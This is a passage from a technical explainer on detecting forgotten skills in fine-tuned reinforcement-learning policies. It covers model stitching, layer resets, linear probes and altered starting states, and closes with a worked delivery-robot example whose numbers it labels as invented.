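A failed stitch is also weak evidence because, as Smith and colleagues note, a good map may exist that nobody has found. Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the readout ignores. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a remedy. They start from random noise and create artificial inputs to which the first network responds almost exactly as it does to real ones. They then fit the map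 on the artificial inputs and test it on real ones. If the second network relies on details that the first ignores, it responds differently to the artificial inputs, and the map fits badly. They tested this only on image classifiers, and a policy's response to such artificial observations may be a poor guide to how it acts on real ones.

For two checkpoints, it makes sense to try the most restrictive option first: direct joining, then a rotation with one overall scale factor, then an affine map. The engineer should fit each map by direct matching on some episodes and test it on others. This should be done in both directions because a layer can lose information. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a layer's input can always be mapped to its output, by the layer itself, but the reverse map may not exist.

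### Restoring or resetting the last layer

Restoring the old last layer is the easiest swap because it only requires copying one set of weights. In the three-action agent whose "left" and "right" weights were exchanged, this brings back the old policy exactly.

Resetting replaces the last layer with random weights and then trains the agent again. The policy starts out random but keeps its old features, so any advantage over training from scratch must come from those features. Wołczyk and colleagues measure this kind of advantage as

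forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A is the average success rate over the whole of training and A₀ is the same average for an agent trained from scratch. If A is 0.6 and A₀ is 0.2, forward transfer is 0.5. Without a reset, forward transfer on the task of pushing an object around a wall was 0.97 for the robot with a penalty on changes to its old actions, and 0.17 for plain fine-tuning.

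Wołczyk and colleagues then reset the last layer before fine-tuning, and every method did worse than without the reset. However, robots with a penalty on changes to their old actions or to important weights still learned faster than a robot trained from scratch. Together, these results suggest that both the features and the readout had carried useful knowledge. Wołczyk and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They also reset the critic's last layer, so some of the slowdown may have come from poor value estimates instead of the lost policy readout. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) carries different combinations of an agent's components over to the next task, which can separate such effects.

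### Probes and altered starting states

Linear probes can show what happened to one piece of information, such as the position of an object. The engineer fits a probe to the old layer, applies it to the new layer, and fits a new probe there. If the old probe still works, the information is in the same directions as before. If only the new probe works, the information has moved, as seems to have happened in Pi0 on altered scenes. If neither works, the layer no longer encodes the information linearly. A probe can succeed on information that the policy ignores, so a swap is still needed to tie the result to behaviour.

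The most direct check for a hidden loss of ability is to start both policies where the loss would matter. Wołczyk and colleagues did this in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game played through a series of rooms. Their starting policy had trained only from Room 7 onwards, and fine-tuning began in the first room. When they placed the agent in Room 7, its success rate fell considerably as fine-tuning went on. Episodes from the usual start could not have revealed this loss until the agent reached Room 7 in normal play, after about 20 million steps. The success rate then began to recover but never returned to its original level.

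An agent can lose skills even when its new training states are close to the old ones. Wołczyk and colleagues copied tasks that a robot already knew, added a constant to every observation in the copies, and had the robot master them before it returned to the originals. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused the robot to forget the original tasks completely.

### Compared with behavioural testing alone

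| | Behavioural testing alone | With activation scores and swaps | Evidence for an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Needs episodes, which can be slow or risky on a real robot | Scores take seconds on recorded states, but hybrids need episodes too | Weak, because action probabilities on the same states are just as cheap |
| Access | Needs only a policy that the engineer can run | Needs activations, and swaps also need the weights | None: this is a disadvantage |
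| Locating a change | Cannot show where in the network it is | Scores suggest a location and swaps test it | Good for swaps, though mainly from language models |
| Warning of untested situations | Works if the tests include altered states | May detect a change before it affects the tested behaviour | Mixed |

Activation scores take less compute than running episodes, but the same pass through each network also gives the action probabilities. Swaps take more compute, since testing two hybrids at each of five layers for 100 episodes each requires 1,000 episodes. Resetting a layer usually takes the most because it requires more training.

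Evidence is mixed on whether activations give early warning of differences in behaviour. Activation similarity on ordinary sentences partly predicted how BERT models differed on trick sentences, but in *RL's Razor* outputs predicted forgetting better than activations did. For Pi0, CKA would have given no warning on the original scenes, and on the altered ones an engineer could have seen the failure by running the policy.

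Most engineers will do better to spend the first hours testing altered starting states and comparing action probabilities. Activations become more useful once those tests have found a change and the engineer needs to locate it.

### A comparison from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer has fine-tuned a simulated delivery robot to work faster and wants to know whether it has lost any abilities. They record 100 episodes from each of the old and new checkpoints and keep 20 well-spaced frames per episode, which gives two sets of 2,000 probe states.

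CKA between the checkpoints is 0.99 in the first layer on both the old and the new policy's states. In the last hidden layer, it is 0.71 on the old policy's states and 0.74 on the new policy's. A control copy, trained for the same number of updates on the old objective, scores 0.97 in that layer, so the layer has changed far more than ordinary drift would explain.

The behaviour looks stable. Average returns are 8.1 before and 8.2 after, out of 10, with a 95 percent interval of −0.3 to 0.5 for the difference. Total variation between the action probabilities averages 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the control copy. Activations differ and behaviour is similar, so the engineer builds hybrids at the last hidden layer. The maps come from direct matching on half of the episodes. These are the hybrids' average returns:

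| Map | New layers, old readout | Old layers, new readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Rotation and overall scaling | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Affine | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Affine, fitted to shuffled pairs | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Affine maps restore the normal return but rotations do not, so the new layer still contains the features the old readout uses, but at different strengths. The new readout has adjusted to those strengths. The low CKA overstated the change on ordinary states.

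Next, the engineer runs both policies in a building where the lift is out of service and the robot has to use a ramp. The old policy completes 88 of 100 deliveries and the new one 41, a drop of 47 percentage points with a 95 percent interval of about 35 to 59. None of the earlier tests included a broken lift. The low CKA was a reason to keep testing, but it did not show that the lift was involved, and this test would have found the fault without the CKA result.

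To find the cause, the engineer trains a probe on the old layer to predict whether the lift is working. The probe is right 96 percent of the time on an equal mix of the two conditions. It is right 58 percent of the time, little better than guessing, when applied to the new layer through the earlier affine map. A probe refitted to the new layer is right 93 percent of the time, so that layer still contains the information.

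The engineer then fits a new affine map on recorded episodes with the broken lift. With this map, the robot completes 84 of 100 fresh deliveries using the new layers and the old readout. This suggests that the fault is in how the new readout uses the layer, and that retraining the last layer may be enough. The engineer retrains only that layer, on a mix of ordinary and broken-lift episodes. The robot now completes 86 of 100 deliveries without the lift, and its return on ordinary episodes is still 8.2. Before replacing the old checkpoint, the engineer repeats the test with a blocked ramp and a low battery.
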